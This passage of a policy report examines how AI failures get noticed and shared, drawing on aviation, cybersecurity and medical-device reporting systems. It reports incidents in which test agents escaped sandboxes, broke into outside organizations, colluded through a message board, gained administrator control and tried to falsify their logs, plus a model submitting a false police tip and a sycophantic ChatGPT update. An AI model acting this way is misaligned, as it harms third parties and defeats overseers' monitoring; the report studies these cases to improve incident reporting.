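However, the researchers had hindsight. They already knew that pelvic mesh had caused pain, and they sorted the reports into topics using the complete set, including those from after 2014. The date of the signal also depended heavily on the comparison, and became unstable when they compared pelvic mesh with all other medical devices. The database does not record how many women have mesh, so it could show that pain made up an unusually large share of complaints about mesh, but not how common pain was among women who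 had it.

The study also does not show that the TGA overlooked the signal for three years. TGA staff knew about problems with mesh before 2013, and they may have noticed the increase in pain reports long before they had a case for withdrawal.

*Signal Detection Using Change Point Analysis to Identify Safety Signals* (Takahashi, Yokoi and colleagues, 2026) offers a warning about this kind of comparison. It examines reports to Japan's regulator about stent grafts, tubes that reinforce the body's main artery. Reports of blood leaking around the graft averaged 39 a month before April 2015 and 84 a month afterward. The regulator issued an alert in July 2017, so it might seem that statistical analysis could have flagged the problem more than two years earlier.

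The researchers reject that conclusion. The regulator issues an alert after expert review, a decision and administrative work, and it does not fully disclose how or when it detects signals. It issues this type of alert when problems continue despite earlier warnings, so it must have known about the leaks for some time.

The April 2015 date also depends on hindsight. The method keeps a running sum of how far each month's count is above or below the average for the whole period, and looks for the point where that sum changes direction. Nobody could have calculated the average in 2015, because the period ended in 2022. When the researchers used only the data available at each point, the evidence for a change passed their threshold in April 2016, apart from a brief false alarm in 2008. When they grouped the reports by quarter, it did not pass the threshold until early 2018, after the alert. The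 method also does not adjust for how many grafts surgeons were using, so an increase in reports could reflect more operations.

The tie between registries and regulators in the study of 30 implants has a similar weakness, since Ren and colleagues could compare only publication dates, which can be misleading. The worldwide recall of the ASR came 34 months after the Australian registry's report, but the TGA was discussing revision rates with the manufacturer before that report came out. The registry's data probably prompted the discussion, so the registry may well have noticed the problem before the regulator, but probably by weeks or months rather than almost three years.

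## Who noticed recent AI failures first

Some recent AI failures are better documented than the failure of the ASR hip, because the companies published timelines that are accurate to the minute in places. The table compares eight failures. Most began at a developer, and the organizations they affected were not always its customers. But a network of deployers would also need someone to notice a fault and then someone to tell the right people.

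| Failure | Began | Who noticed first | When affected parties heard | When an authority heard | When it was fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | Hugging Face, by July 13 | Hugging Face learned the source on July 20 | Law enforcement by July 16 | Attack ended July 13; OpenAI shut down the main model by July 25 |
| Anthropic's test models break into three organizations | April 2026 | Anthropic, July 23–24 | From July 27 | Unclear | Anthropic stopped the tests on July 23 |
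| A Claude model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | July 18, 2026 | Anthropic, late September | October 7 | October 7, as the affected party | Anthropic had cut internet access for internal tests by October 9 |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 2026 | Apparently OpenAI | About a month later | About a month later, as the affected party | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers | OpenAI confirmed it on September 5 | The EU has a report but will not date it | Unclear |
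| A ChatGPT update flatters users | April 25, 2025 | Users, within days | Within days | No report known | Withdrawal began April 28 |
| Three bugs make Claude's answers worse | August 5, 2025 | Users, during August | September | No report known | During September |
| The Epic Sepsis Model misses most cases | In use at Michigan by December 2018 | Michigan's staff and researchers | June 2021 | No report known | New version in 2022, but many hospitals kept the old one |

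In five of the eight cases, someone outside the developer noticed first: a victim, a group of researchers, a customer and, twice, ordinary users. No formal network seems to have carried the news in any of them. People found out from blog posts, social media, a medical journal or the company at fault.

Eight cases are too few to tell how often outsiders notice a failure first, and the sample probably overrepresents the cases where they did. If a developer catches a bad update within an hour and reverses it, the public rarely hears about it. The sample also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed.

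### Hugging Face and OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test for which the company had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The agents read internal data in Hugging Face's systems and copied some private code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

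Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, using software in which a language model sorts through security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model the agent used. By then Hugging Face had removed the intruder, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement.

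It is less clear exactly when Hugging Face detected the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on a *Wall Street Journal* report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday, July 11. Hugging Face's own post, written on a Thursday, says it detected the attack "earlier this week." Both could be right. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

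OpenAI took longer to understand its own part. Its August technical report gives these dates:

- July 17: having read about the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.
- July 19: a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. Staff traced it to the hacking test but saw no link to Hugging Face.
- July 20: investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack.

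During its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of one of OpenAI's servers and an outside account that the agents had used. The two companies then realized that they were probably investigating the same incident. The programmer Simon Willison drew up a similar timeline from OpenAI's talk at a security conference, and called this accidental discovery a favorite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

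In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally." That fairly describes the July 19 alert, but the alert came six days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* carries a Reuters report in which two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI recognized its role only after Hugging Face's post. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but would not specify them. METR did not examine the question because OpenAI's own investigation was outside the agreed scope, but the dates in OpenAI's report establish that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first.

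### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before July 11. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

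Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." According to OpenAI's report, its incident response leaders did not realize in early July how significant the message board was. So people had noticed the problem and written some of it down, but the news had not reached those who could have stopped the tests, and a network between organizations can do little about a warning that isn't passed on within one of them.

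These tests also had weaker monitoring than paying customers get. OpenAI offers customers a system in which a second model reviews risky actions, but it had not been using that system in these tests. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each test run OpenAI tried it on.

The agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found that they had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. If agents ever changed those logs, a victim's records might be the only reliable ones.

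### What faster sharing could have changed

If Hugging Face had sent the server address and the outside account to a closed group of security teams when it stopped the attack on July 13, and OpenAI had belonged to that group, OpenAI might have recognized its own server up to a week earlier. The public post of July 16 left out such details. The week mattered because on July 19 the agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. However, a company may have good reasons to withhold details during a police investigation, and Hugging Face was still working out what the intruder had taken.

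The post also advised other organizations to have a model they can run on their own computers ready before an attack. Hugging Face had first tried to analyze logs of the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Tom's Hardware names the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run itself.

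A deployer would notice this kind of failure before a developer would, because a refusal looks like a working safeguard and only the customer knows that the request came from a victim. A user group or an ISAC could also share the lesson without embarrassing anyone.

The authorities learned of the attack at different times and through different routes. The victim told law enforcement. California's emergency office, which receives developers' reports under SB 53, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At the same hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

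### Anthropic searches its own logs

OpenAI's disclosure led directly to the discovery of other incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began reviewing its own hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all such tests the same day. By July 24 it had reviewed enough of the 141,006 test runs to identify three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems.

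The models had been instructed to break into fictional targets and told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside company that built the tests. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.

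Anthropic tried to notify the three organizations on July 27. It reached two, and neither had detected anything. So Hugging Face may be unusual among victims in having detected the attack on it. It is a technology company that uses AI to monitor its alerts, and the attack involved hundreds of agents. A small firm is less likely to notice a single agent that uses a weak password.

One outside party, the public library where Claude published the malicious software, protected later users by automatically removing it after about an hour. But nobody learned from the removal that an AI developer's test had gone wrong. Anthropic found that out only when it read its own transcripts, three months after the first incident.

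In its account, Anthropic credits OpenAI's public report with prompting the review and does not mention the private channel both companies have through the Frontier Model Forum. The public post was enough in this case, perhaps because the incident was already so prominent that every developer had to ask whether it had the same problem. An ordinary fault would attract much less attention.

Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases the search found came from tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic was in effect a customer with a faulty product, and the partner's other customers, if they ran similar tests, needed a warning most. A user group for customers of testing companies could have warned them.

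Anthropic's explanation also changed after the first announcement. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment, but in a later assessment it called the actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. When its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model still took offensive actions. If Anthropic had waited to settle the cause before telling anyone, the affected organizations would have heard much later.

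### The false police tip and the Medicare portal

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic detected the problem in late September and told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

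That was 81 days after the tip. Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed, and the call to the police came only a week or two later. The police had the tip from the first day but had no reason to connect it with an AI company, since their website presumably gets plenty of spam from people. The police called the delay unacceptable.

A peer network might have helped if other organizations had shared what they saw. The same round of disclosures covered actions on several government websites, including 20 incomplete visa applications that another Claude model filed with the State Department. Each agency saw one odd submission. An analyst who received several of them, with times and network addresses, might have traced them to the same company. But someone at an agency would first have had to report what looked like junk mail as a possible AI incident, which seems unlikely.

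In the Medicare case, most of the delay came after someone had detected the failure. A network could fairly easily prevent misdirected warnings, like OpenAI's email to a public inbox, by keeping a list of whom to contact at each member organization. It could have shortened the month-long wait only if members had agreed to a deadline.

The German wiki is an intermediate case. The agents used it for two months, and The Next Web points out that no existing monitoring caught them. OpenAI confirmed the episode on September 5, although Reuters had established that the company's leaders knew about it weeks earlier. The company called the agents' behavior misaligned and promised a framework for disclosing such events.

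### Faults that users noticed

Deployers are more likely to see a model's performance decline than to experience such a break-in. Two episodes of decline from 2025 are useful examples because the developers published postmortems.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged some bad decisions. Users posted many examples on social media over the following weekend, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

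In its postmortem, published that May, OpenAI openly described what its checks had missed. The new version did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, so the company relied on the good test results and the users' approval. The trial was a particularly poor check because people tend to like flattery.

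OpenAI withdrew the ChatGPT update three days after releasing it, and a formal network probably could not have made this much faster. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, the fault was obvious in a screenshot, and nobody risked a lawsuit by posting one. A hospital that found the same fault in a tool for patients would have had none of these advantages.

Anthropic's problems that summer took longer to sort out. Three bugs affected the systems that run Claude for customers. The first appeared on August 5 and sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of request. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The other two bugs appeared on August 25 and 26, and one of them sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

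Users complained throughout August. In its September 17 postmortem, Anthropic admitted that it could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual grumbling. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, the complaints did not seem to have a common cause.

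A peer network of deployers would probably have been most useful in this case. A customer who got one bad answer because of the routing bug was likely to get more, while another customer had no trouble at all. The bug hardly affected customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud. If a few dozen companies had reported the model, date, access route and their own error rates in the same format, an analyst could have seen that the errors depended on the route, which would have suggested a problem with the servers rather than the model.

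It would have worked only if the companies measured error rates. A software company can count how often the model's code fails its tests. A law firm that uses Claude to summarize contracts may have nothing to count, and could report little more than an impression that the summaries had recently gotten worse.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The sepsis model is an older and simpler kind of AI, and its failure took much longer to establish. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis.

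They measured how well the score distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it, using the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect tool would give 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the value at Michigan was 0.63.

At the threshold Michigan used, the tool set off alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. The tool also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7%) in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

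Michigan had been calculating the scores for at least two and a half years by the time the results came out, and hundreds of other hospitals were using the tool. Epic disputed the findings, arguing among other things that hospitals needed to adjust the threshold to their own patients. Epic in effect conceded part of the researchers' point with the second version, which hospitals can tune on their own patients, but many organizations were slow to replace the first.

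A registry could have reached the result sooner. Hospitals using the tool already had the scores and the patients' diagnoses, so someone only had to compare them. Michigan took more than ten months to accumulate its 38,455 stays. Twenty hospitals of the same size would have accumulated that many in about 16 days, though they would first have had to agree on how to define sepsis, since doctors use several definitions.

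## Whether members report failures and whether reports lead to action

Twenty hospitals could judge a sepsis tool in 16 days only if all of them sent their data, but each would have a reason to leave the reporting to the others. A hospital that reports a failure spends staff time and risks embarrassment or a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to the hospitals that read the report. Economists use the term "free rider" for someone who enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it.

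Suppose two deployers, A and B, use the same model. A report is worth 5 points to the deployer that receives it and costs 2 points to the one that sends it. In each cell, A's result comes first:

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| A stays silent | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

A is 2 points better off staying silent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both stay silent and get nothing, although each would have had 3 points if both had reported.

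The two members are more likely to report failures if they expect to keep exchanging reports, because each can stop for good once the other does. With these numbers, continuing to report is the better choice for each if there is always at least a 40% chance of another round. The threat of stopping works less well in a network of 50. The others could expel a member that never reports, but they often couldn't tell whether it was hiding failures or had none.

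### What economic models predict

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn analyzed a subtler version of the problem, with ISACs in mind, in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, two firms each decide how much to spend on security, and a firm that learns from the other can spend less. In the simplest case, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of the recipient's own spending.

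Suppose two firms would each spend $100,000 on security if they were alone. If each shares half of what it learns, both can cut their spending to about $67,000 and be just as secure, because each receives about $33,000 worth of knowledge from the other. If one firm then stops sharing, its partner has to spend $100,000 again. The firm that stopped still receives half of what its partner learns, so it needs to spend only $50,000. It saves about $17,000, while its partner spends about $33,000 more. When firms can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome in the model is that neither shares anything.

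Sharing costs firms nothing in this model, because they don't have to write reports and no information leaks. A firm withholds information only because a partner that receives less help will spend more, and so have more to share in return. Real deployers have further reasons to stay silent.

Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the other members' losses and paying it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those others would expect if everyone shared and spent as they should. Each member would then care about the others' losses as much as its own. But the network would have to verify every loss and estimate in advance how many losses good behavior would prevent, which is hard for a new AI tool.

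*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) added customers to the model and reached a more hopeful result. Two competing firms can both gain business by sharing, because customers feel safer when firms work together on security. But a firm that shares may lose some of its customers if its report leaks.

Under these assumptions, a firm shares more when its rival does. Larger firms share more, and so do firms whose products are closer substitutes, partly because sharing reduces price competition between them. The firms never share everything, but this follows almost directly from the assumption that if they did, leaks would cost more than the added business is worth. If cooperation doesn't attract customers, they share nothing.

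Many AI deployers probably don't meet that last condition. Most patients don't know which AI tools a hospital uses, so they are unlikely to choose a hospital because it shares reports of AI failures. A software company that sells to other businesses may gain more from sharing, since its customers are more likely to ask how it handles AI failures.

In both models, firms gain knowledge by spending money on security. But many AI failures cost almost nothing to discover, as when nurses notice too many alerts, and the main barrier to reporting them is fear of exposure. Free riding on others' effort matters more for monitoring. For example, a clinic might not check its ambient scribe's notes because it expects a larger hospital to catch any fault.

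### Why pilots report

US aviation workers send thousands of reports a month to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), often about their own mistakes. The system received about 400 reports a month when it began. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The aviation news outlet AIN (2025) put the 2025 average at 11,000 a month. In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports, about 70% of them from pilots and the rest from flight attendants, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

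The system exists because one airline's warning did not reach another. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

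The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, started a reporting program in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more if somebody else received the reports, and NASA took over that job in 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the procedure:

- Two analysts read each report within five working days. If they need more detail, they can phone the person who sent it.
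- They remove everything that could identify the people involved. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, with a date stamp as proof of filing, and keeps no copy.
- If a report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to an organization that could fix it.
- Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not ask NASA for reports or use them to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which go to the authorities with the names included.

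Reporting also protects pilots from some penalties. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license as long as the pilot filed a report within 10 days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

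A pilot who makes a mistake and suspects that a controller noticed therefore has a personal reason to file promptly. Gabriel Accascina describes such a case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom*. Accascina clipped the airspace around a busy airport after mistaking the controller's "remain clear" for "you are cleared," because another radio call had drowned out part of the instruction. Accascina credits both NASA's neutrality and the limited immunity with making it safe to tell the truth.

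In the example of the two deployers, the sender loses 2 points by reporting. If filing a report also protected the sender from a penalty, and that protection was worth 3 points, each deployer would report whether or not the other did.

### What AI deployers lack

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has proposed a system for reporting AI near misses, guided by aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach. Both developers and deployers would report to it. For hospitals, ECRI and the patient safety organizations already play a role similar to NASA's part in the aviation system, and they cannot punish anyone. Banks, law firms and software companies do not seem to have an equivalent for ordinary AI errors.

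The FAA's half is harder to copy because the agency could offer leniency only by giving up a penalty. A regulator is unlikely to fine a hospital because its AI scribe left out the word "not." The hospital is more worried about lawsuits and bad publicity, which an AI regulator could not waive. A reader of Accascina's essay also doubted that lawmakers would offer immunity to AI companies after the summer's break-ins. That objection applies less to a clinic that reports a fault in another company's product.

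Pilots can also report without asking their airline, and nurses can likewise tell ECRI about a suspected error. But a useful report about a frontier model often needs logs and version details that only the employer has, so managers and lawyers may have to approve it.

### Who contributes to cybersecurity networks

Cybersecurity has the most evidence on whether organizations keep sharing once they join a network. In 2016 CISA opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which companies and government agencies exchange technical signs of attacks in a form that computers can read. A 2015 law gives legal protection to companies that share this way. Participation still fell sharply:

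| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 304 | 135 | 88 | 105 |
| Indicators shared | 12.0 million | 0.8 million | 1.1 million | 10.3 million |

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, examined the decline in 2024. As The Record reported, CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. Indicators fell 93% largely because one federal agency stopped sharing, citing unspecified security concerns.

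The recovery in 2024 was similarly fragile. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) attributes it mainly to one cybersecurity company, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views of the service. Only ten answered, all private organizations, and they found it useful.

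Contributions are also uneven in cybersecurity. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (2022) examined a community of 1,908 organizations that share threat information on a common platform. Ten of them contributed two-thirds of the entries. About three-quarters shared nothing with the whole community, though they may have shared privately in smaller groups.

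This is not necessarily a problem, since one warning can help any number of readers and a small firm may have nothing to add. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) argues that volume is also a poor measure of who contributes, because it ignores whether the information is correct, relevant and useful. A hospital that documents one fault well could help others more than one that forwards a hundred vague complaints. But if most reports in an AI network came from large, well-staffed hospitals, members would hear mainly about the faults those hospitals find, and might never learn of one that appears only with an older scanner at a rural clinic.

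A network can have many members and still collect little new information. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) examines the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members that published a list of dangerous internet domains. The group mostly gathered information that the security industry already had. Strict quality checks kept false alarms low but pushed the list toward ordinary phishing and similar abuse, and only 1.4% to 3.6% of it concerned COVID-19.

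The volunteers were most useful on the small part of the list related to COVID-19. According to *Helping hands*, existing detection systems had already detected 58.4% of the domains on the whole list, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. An AI network that accepted only confirmed faults could end up mostly repeating what vendors already knew. Its members' most valuable reports would probably be those that nobody could yet confirm.

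### Reports without action

A network can receive many reports and still fail to prevent an accident. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The federal accident investigator, the NTSB, later judged that the design of the airspace posed an "intolerable risk" and issued urgent recommendations. It also found that aviation records from the years before the collision contained thousands of close calls near the airport.

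Before the TWA crash, United had not shared the warning outside the company. Evidence of the close calls near Reagan airport was already on file, but somebody still had to count them, decide there were too many, and change the airspace. NASA's reporting system could not have ordered that change because it has no authority to correct problems. It depends on the recipients of its alerts to act. By April 2026 it had issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

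Many alerts lead to fixes, often when the fix is cheap and one organization can make it alone. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather. After another, the FAA arranged to correct a chart that showed the wrong direction for a holding pattern. Redesigning the airspace around a busy airport is a much bigger job, and airlines, the military and the FAA may want different things from it.

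AI deployers have an advantage here because they can often act on a warning themselves. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts without asking anyone, whereas a pilot cannot close an airway. But organizations that can act may still delay, as hospitals did in moving away from Epic's first sepsis model. Stopping a frontier model that thousands of employees use every day would also be much more disruptive than silencing one alert. A network could ask members what they did about each warning, to at least identify the warnings that everyone had ignored.

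### The shared fate of nuclear plants

US nuclear operators formed a peer body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Its members have strong reasons both to report failures and to act on reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how INPO accredits operators, sends peers to inspect plants, and pools data on incidents.

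An accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public and regulators against every other plant, and an owner cannot use a reactor for anything else. An insurer that the industry owns jointly also supports INPO, and it charges lower premiums for good performance. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, so the head of a poorly run plant has to face colleagues who could suffer for its mistakes.

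Serious incidents have declined sharply since then. Trout and colleagues credit INPO and the insurers with much of the decline, but stricter regulation and better equipment probably helped too.

Shared harm gives the two deployers in the example a different reason to report than the FAA's leniency does. Suppose A's report would prevent an accident at B that would also make A lose 3 points. A then loses 3 points if it stays silent and 2 if it reports, so it should warn B even if B never sends anything back.

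AI deployers mostly share suppliers, but one deployer's failure does not necessarily harm the others. Trout and colleagues say that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of organizations at once. This makes other deployers' reports more valuable, but it gives a deployer no extra reason to send its own. If one hospital's AI summaries drop the word "not," another hospital loses nothing as long as its own summaries are correct.

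A terrible accident might still cause patients to distrust medical AI everywhere, or lawmakers to restrict it. But a hospital could go back to writing its own notes, while a nuclear operator would lose its business. Frontier model developers are more like the nuclear operator. Trout and colleagues think an AI disaster could set adoption back by a decade, as accidents did for nuclear power.

Banks may feel more common interest, at least when somebody attacks them. At the panel that Cybersecurity Dive covered, Denise Anderson recalled that Iran-linked hackers attacking US banks in 2012 hit a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it had the same name as a large institution. Members of the financial ISAC sent staff to help it reopen. They might be less willing to help a bank whose own AI agent had made bad payments.

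### Insurers as collectors of incident data

Insurers have a financial interest in failures at many organizations at once. If one fault harms a hundred policyholders, their insurer may have to pay a hundred claims. An insurer therefore has some of the concern for everyone's losses that Gordon and colleagues wanted to create with charges and subsidies.

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents and near misses. It would combine public reports, claims and private data from policyholders, and record details such as the model and its version, the kind of harm, the estimated loss and any known cause. Insurers would use it to set prices and work out which precautions prevent losses. Deployers would have a reason to report the worst failures, because they would want the insurer to pay.

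Anesthesiology is the best precedent. Malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims, studied what had gone wrong, and recommended safer practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better technology may account for some of the improvement.

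Claims would be a slow source of warnings about AI because many lawsuits take months or years to resolve, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. Claims also leave out failures that cause no loss, such as a scribe's mistake that a doctor corrects before it reaches the patient. Insurers could ask about near misses separately, but a policyholder might worry that an honest answer would raise its premium. Trout and colleagues doubt that voluntary systems or pressure from insurers will persuade developers to share embarrassing near misses, and they expect governments will have to require some disclosure.

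Insurers may not know that a claim involves AI. As of March 2026, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in general policies that do not mention AI, such as cyber and professional liability insurance. An insurer could record a missed allergy as ordinary malpractice, just as a hospital might. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, which would leave those failures out of the claims data.

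Insurers also have reasons to keep secrets. They often hoard loss data because it helps them set better prices than their competitors, and the major cyber insurers did not form a data-sharing partnership until 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that hoarding will be less profitable with AI because the data goes out of date within months. But a shared database would go out of date just as fast, so insurers might also be less willing to pay for one. Insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

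The proposal's lead author works for an AI underwriting firm, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers, so they have a commercial interest in a larger market for AI insurance. But they openly acknowledge most of these weaknesses.

Insurers might do more good by rewarding deployers for reporting than by collecting the reports themselves. A hospital's insurer could offer a discount for joining Assess-AI or for reporting near misses to ECRI, much as nuclear insurers reward good performance. The discount would give each hospital a reason to report even if others did not, and other hospitals could learn of a fault long before anyone filed a claim.

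## Liability, confidentiality and vendor contracts

An insurance discount gives a hospital little reason to report an AI failure if it expects the report to be used against it in court. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial, during a stage called discovery. If a patient sues over a wrong dose, the patient's lawyer can ask for every email and report about the AI tool that produced it. The hospital has to hand them over unless a legal privilege protects them.

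As Hoefer points out, a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. These details can help a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. If a hospital reports on March 1 that its AI scribe has invented three doses, and a patient receives a fourth invented dose on March 20, the report is evidence that the hospital already knew of the danger.

A warning creates the same problem for the organizations that receive it. If it reaches 50 hospitals, each has known of the failure since a specific date, and any that keeps using the tool unchanged may have to explain why. Those that act are in a better position because Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a plaintiff from using a later safety fix to prove negligence, though many courts do not extend this protection to the report that led to the fix.

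A court can order a company to hand over an incident report even if the company's lawyers commissioned it. After a 2019 theft of customer data from Capital One, the security firm Mandiant investigated for the bank's lawyers. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing it. The court found that the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also sent copies to regulators and dozens of employees.

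Regulators can also demand documents. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents on safety incidents. The FTC was investigating developers, but a developer's incident files may well include complaints from deployers, so a hospital that complains to its vendor in confidence cannot be sure that the complaint will stay with the vendor.

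Privacy law limits what a report can contain. US hospitals can usually share medical information freely once they have removed 18 kinds of identifier. But these identifiers include exact dates of treatment, which another hospital might need to match an error to a software update. Banks and law firms also have duties of confidentiality to their customers and clients.

A vendor may also sue a customer for disparagement. In general it would have to show that the customer said something false about the product and that it lost business as a result. A true report is defensible, but its truth may be hard to establish when nobody knows whether an error came from the model, the microphone or the hospital's settings. Even a true statement could breach a contract in which the hospital promised not to disparage the product.

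### Reports to a patient safety organization

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives US health care providers stronger protection than most deployers have, by creating a privilege for "patient safety work product." This is mainly material that a provider prepares for and reports to a patient safety organization (PSO), along with the PSO's own analysis. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain it or use it as evidence in state or federal court, and regulators cannot demand it. A narrow exception allows disclosure in criminal cases after a judge has examined the material in private.

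The Act requires that the material could improve safety, quality or outcomes, but the hospital does not need to know what caused the error. The privilege can therefore cover material about AI faults, such as an invented dose or a drifting sepsis score, and about a near miss that may turn out to have nothing to do with AI.

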